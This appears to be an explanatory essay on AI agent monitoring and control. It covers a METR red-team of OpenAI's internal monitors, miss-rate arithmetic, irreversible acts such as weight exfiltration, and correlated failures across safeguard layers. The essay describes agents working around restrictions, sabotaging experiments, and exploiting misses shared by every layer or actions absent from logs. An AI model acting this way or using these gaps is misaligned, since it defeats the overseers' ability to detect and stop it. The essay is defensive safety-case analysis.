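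*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, October 2026) reported that METR's three-week test had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the fixes. OpenAI also now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

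The test examined what agents could do in principle, so it doesn't show that any agent had exploited the gaps. The test matters to a safety case because a developer can measure a monitor's miss rate accurately and still not know whether an agent could avoid or disable the monitor. Rein and Kaufman had access to OpenAI's code and configuration and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers, so they could test the system in a depth that most outsiders could not.

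### When one miss is enough

A miss rate counts every miss equally. Suppose two gates each stop 990 of 1,000 violations. One lets through ten deletions of test files, while the other lets through nine deletions and one theft of the model's weights. Both have a miss rate of 1%, but only the second let through a violation that could lead to catastrophe.

The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If a developer's agents make ten catastrophic attempts in a year and the gate has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%.

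The developer can cut the risk sharply, to 2%, by withdrawing every copy of the model after the first blocked attempt, because a catastrophe then happens only if the gate misses the first attempt. This is a good argument for combining a gate with a strong response. It resembles one of Anthropic's arguments in August, that a model would probably get caught at least once before it succeeded.

The argument works only if people recognise the first attempt for what it is. thezvi doubts they would, because developers already detect and tolerate a lot of misconduct, and the early signs of something worse might look the same. Models work around restrictions to finish tasks so often that a developer would be reluctant to withdraw a model every time. If staff dismissed the first blocked attempt as ordinary recklessness, the model would get more chances.

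Even a 2% risk of catastrophe would be very high. To reduce it to 0.1%, the developer would need a gate that misses at most one attempt in a thousand. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 test attempts without a miss.

Monitoring after the event can limit some kinds of harm. If a monitor detects a week later that an agent sabotaged an experiment, staff can discard the result and repeat the work. But if a model has copied its weights to computers outside the developer's control, an alert a week later can't undo that. Anthropic's August report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately for this reason. Even a monitor that never missed an irreversible act would fail to prevent it if the alarm always came afterwards.

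Slow monitoring can still help if the preparations for an irreversible act take several days, as the attack on Hugging Face did. A safety case therefore needs to compare the time from the first visible step to the irreversible one with the time staff take to receive an alert, understand it and stop the agent. If the act needs only a single call, staff have no time to intervene, so a check has to block the call before it runs.

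### Several imperfect layers

Developers combine several safeguards because each has limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a combination of alignment training, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's internal monitoring also has several layers, including probes that read a model's internal activity, AI agents that investigate suspicious behaviour and people who respond.

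Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of violations and that either can stop an action by itself. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

of violations. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. Real layers probably lie somewhere in between. In the middle row of the table, 5% of violations are of a kind that every layer misses, and the layers' other misses are independent.

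| How the layers fail | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Half of each layer's misses are shared | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| On the same cases | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With shared misses, the third layer has almost no effect, and no number of similar layers would bring the rate below 5%.

Anthropic's study of paid testers gives a rough measure of how failures overlap. If the testers and the classifier had made errors independently, about 100 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The overlap made little difference to the total only because the testers approved almost everything. Nobody in the study chose commands to exploit errors the two shared.

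A capable agent could use only the kind of violation that every layer misses. In the middle row, such an agent gets through every time, however many layers there are. The danger is greater when the layers resemble each other. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one frontier AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. If several layers use similar models, they may make the same errors. If they all read the same log, an action missing from the log gets past all of them.

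A reasonable reply to this objection is that the agent has to know or guess how every layer works, and one mistake may expose it. It may also have no safe way to practise. Layers of different kinds make its task harder, because a payment that a judge approves can still exceed a cap, and a command that looks harmless still can't reach the network if the sandbox has no connection. This argument is strong for agents that are poor at hiding their intentions, which probably includes most current models. It weakens as agents get better at covert action, which is also when the developer can rely least on the other parts of the safety case.

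How the layers are connected also matters. The second stage of Claude Code's classifier can overrule the first, so adding it raised the miss rate. A developer who treated the stages as two layers of protection and multiplied their miss rates would badly underestimate the combined rate.

Testing each layer separately can't show how well they protect together, because every row of the table starts from the same 10%. The developer has to run the same attacks against all the layers at once, using attackers who know how each layer works and can look for weaknesses that the layers share. To support a combined miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, about 300 such attacks would all have to fail. Even then, the figure would hold only against agents no better at finding shared weaknesses than those attackers.
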